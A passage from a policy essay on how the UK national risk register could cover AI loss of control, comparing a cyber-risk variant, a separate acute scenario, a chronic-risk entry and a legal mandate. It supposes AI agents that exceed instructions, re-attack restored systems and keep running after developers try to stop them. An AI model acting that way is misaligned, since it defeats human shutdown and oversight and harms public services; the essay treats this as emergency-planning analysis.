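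Officials have already solved this administrative problem for other hazards. In the contents list of the 2025 register, the UK government put "malicious drone incident" under accidents and systems failures. The 2026 register has separate entries for deliberate, accidental and natural disruption of space services. Officials could likewise treat an AI system that a person directs to attack as a malicious risk, and one that exceeds its instructions as an accident, assessed over a five-year period.

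The last difference is that the harm could go far beyond the top of the impact scale. The same was true of pandemic influenza, and the government still planned for it.

A risk register is for emergencies that leave people able to respond. Planners could do more with a severe loss-of-control scenario from which the country recovers than with one that ends in extinction, and a reasonable worst case already excludes highly unlikely extremes. But ministers who saw only the recoverable scenario might spend too little on prevention, so they would also need a separate assessment of the extreme outcomes.

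### Four forms an entry could take

The easiest change would be to add an AI variant to an existing cyber or digital risk, as a linked scenario like those for floods. According to Infosecurity Magazine, in the new water entry an attacker uses destructive malware to make a company lose control of its systems, and recovery takes several months. An AI variant could keep those consequences and change the cause. *When digital systems fail*, a report from the United Nations disaster risk agency (UNDRR), also recommends that governments treat unintentional digital disruption as a core risk.

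Another incident like those of July 2026 would favour a variant, particularly if it disrupted a British service but ended when the developer switched off its agents. The weakness of a variant is that outage planners generally assume the cause has stopped or will stay put while engineers repair the damage, whereas agents that are still active could break into the restored system again.

To pass the test in the older UK government guide, a separate acute scenario would need consequences that no other entry covers. The response to the attack is the best candidate for such a consequence. To remove the agents, officials might have to ask foreign companies to shut down computers that also run hospitals, shops or banks. Somebody would have to decide whether the shutdown would do more harm than the attack, and an ordinary outage plan might not specify who makes that decision.

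The most persuasive evidence for a separate scenario would be agents that kept running, even for a day, after their developer tried to stop them. Independent tests in which a model did this on realistic networks would also help, though less. Without either kind of evidence, the steering group could reasonably object that the scenario is a cyber attack with an unusual cause. The hazard might still qualify on severity alone, as the rules in 2012 allowed.

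A fuller entry in the chronic risks analysis would suit the passive form of loss of control, a slow drift into dependence on AI. Chapter 3 of the UK government's 2015 *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies*, on methodology, left "technological advances" off the matrix as a longer-term trend, and most AI risks still fit that description. In its response to the 2023 register, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience wanted the assessment of chronic risks to include extreme risks and look 15 to 25 years ahead, which would allow for AI systems much more capable than today's.

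Evidence of growing dependence on AI would favour a fuller chronic entry. The Singapore Consensus notes that AI developers increasingly use AI to oversee other AI, including in safety tests, and that their staff may struggle to check the results. But a chronic entry would leave a sudden loss of control without an emergency plan.

The science department could partly fill that gap by publishing its AI risk register. The UK government's *Health Security Risk Assessment* (2025) is a possible model. It complements the national register with more detail on health emergencies, gives a reasonable worst-case scenario for each risk and looks five years ahead. An AI version could give hospitals and councils scenarios to plan with while officials decide on a national entry. Outside experts could also criticise the scenarios.

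The remaining option is for Parliament to require an assessment of AI loss of control by law, whether or not a department proposed one, as the US Congress did for global catastrophes. In July 2026 Ahmed reported that American legislators from both parties had just introduced an AI Kill Switch Act. A British mandate would become more attractive if departments kept declining to propose a scenario, or if companies refused to share the evidence officials needed to write one. The support of more than 125 lawmakers is a start, but far from a majority in Parliament.

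The American precedents suggest that such a law would work better with a measurable task and a deadline, which NASA had for its asteroid survey but the 2022 Act did not set for its emergency strategy. A British law might require the government to publish a scenario within a year, name the department responsible and reassess the risk whenever an agreed test result or incident occurred. It should also give officials access to AI developers' evidence, because a duty to assess AI would achieve little if officials saw only what developers chose to share.
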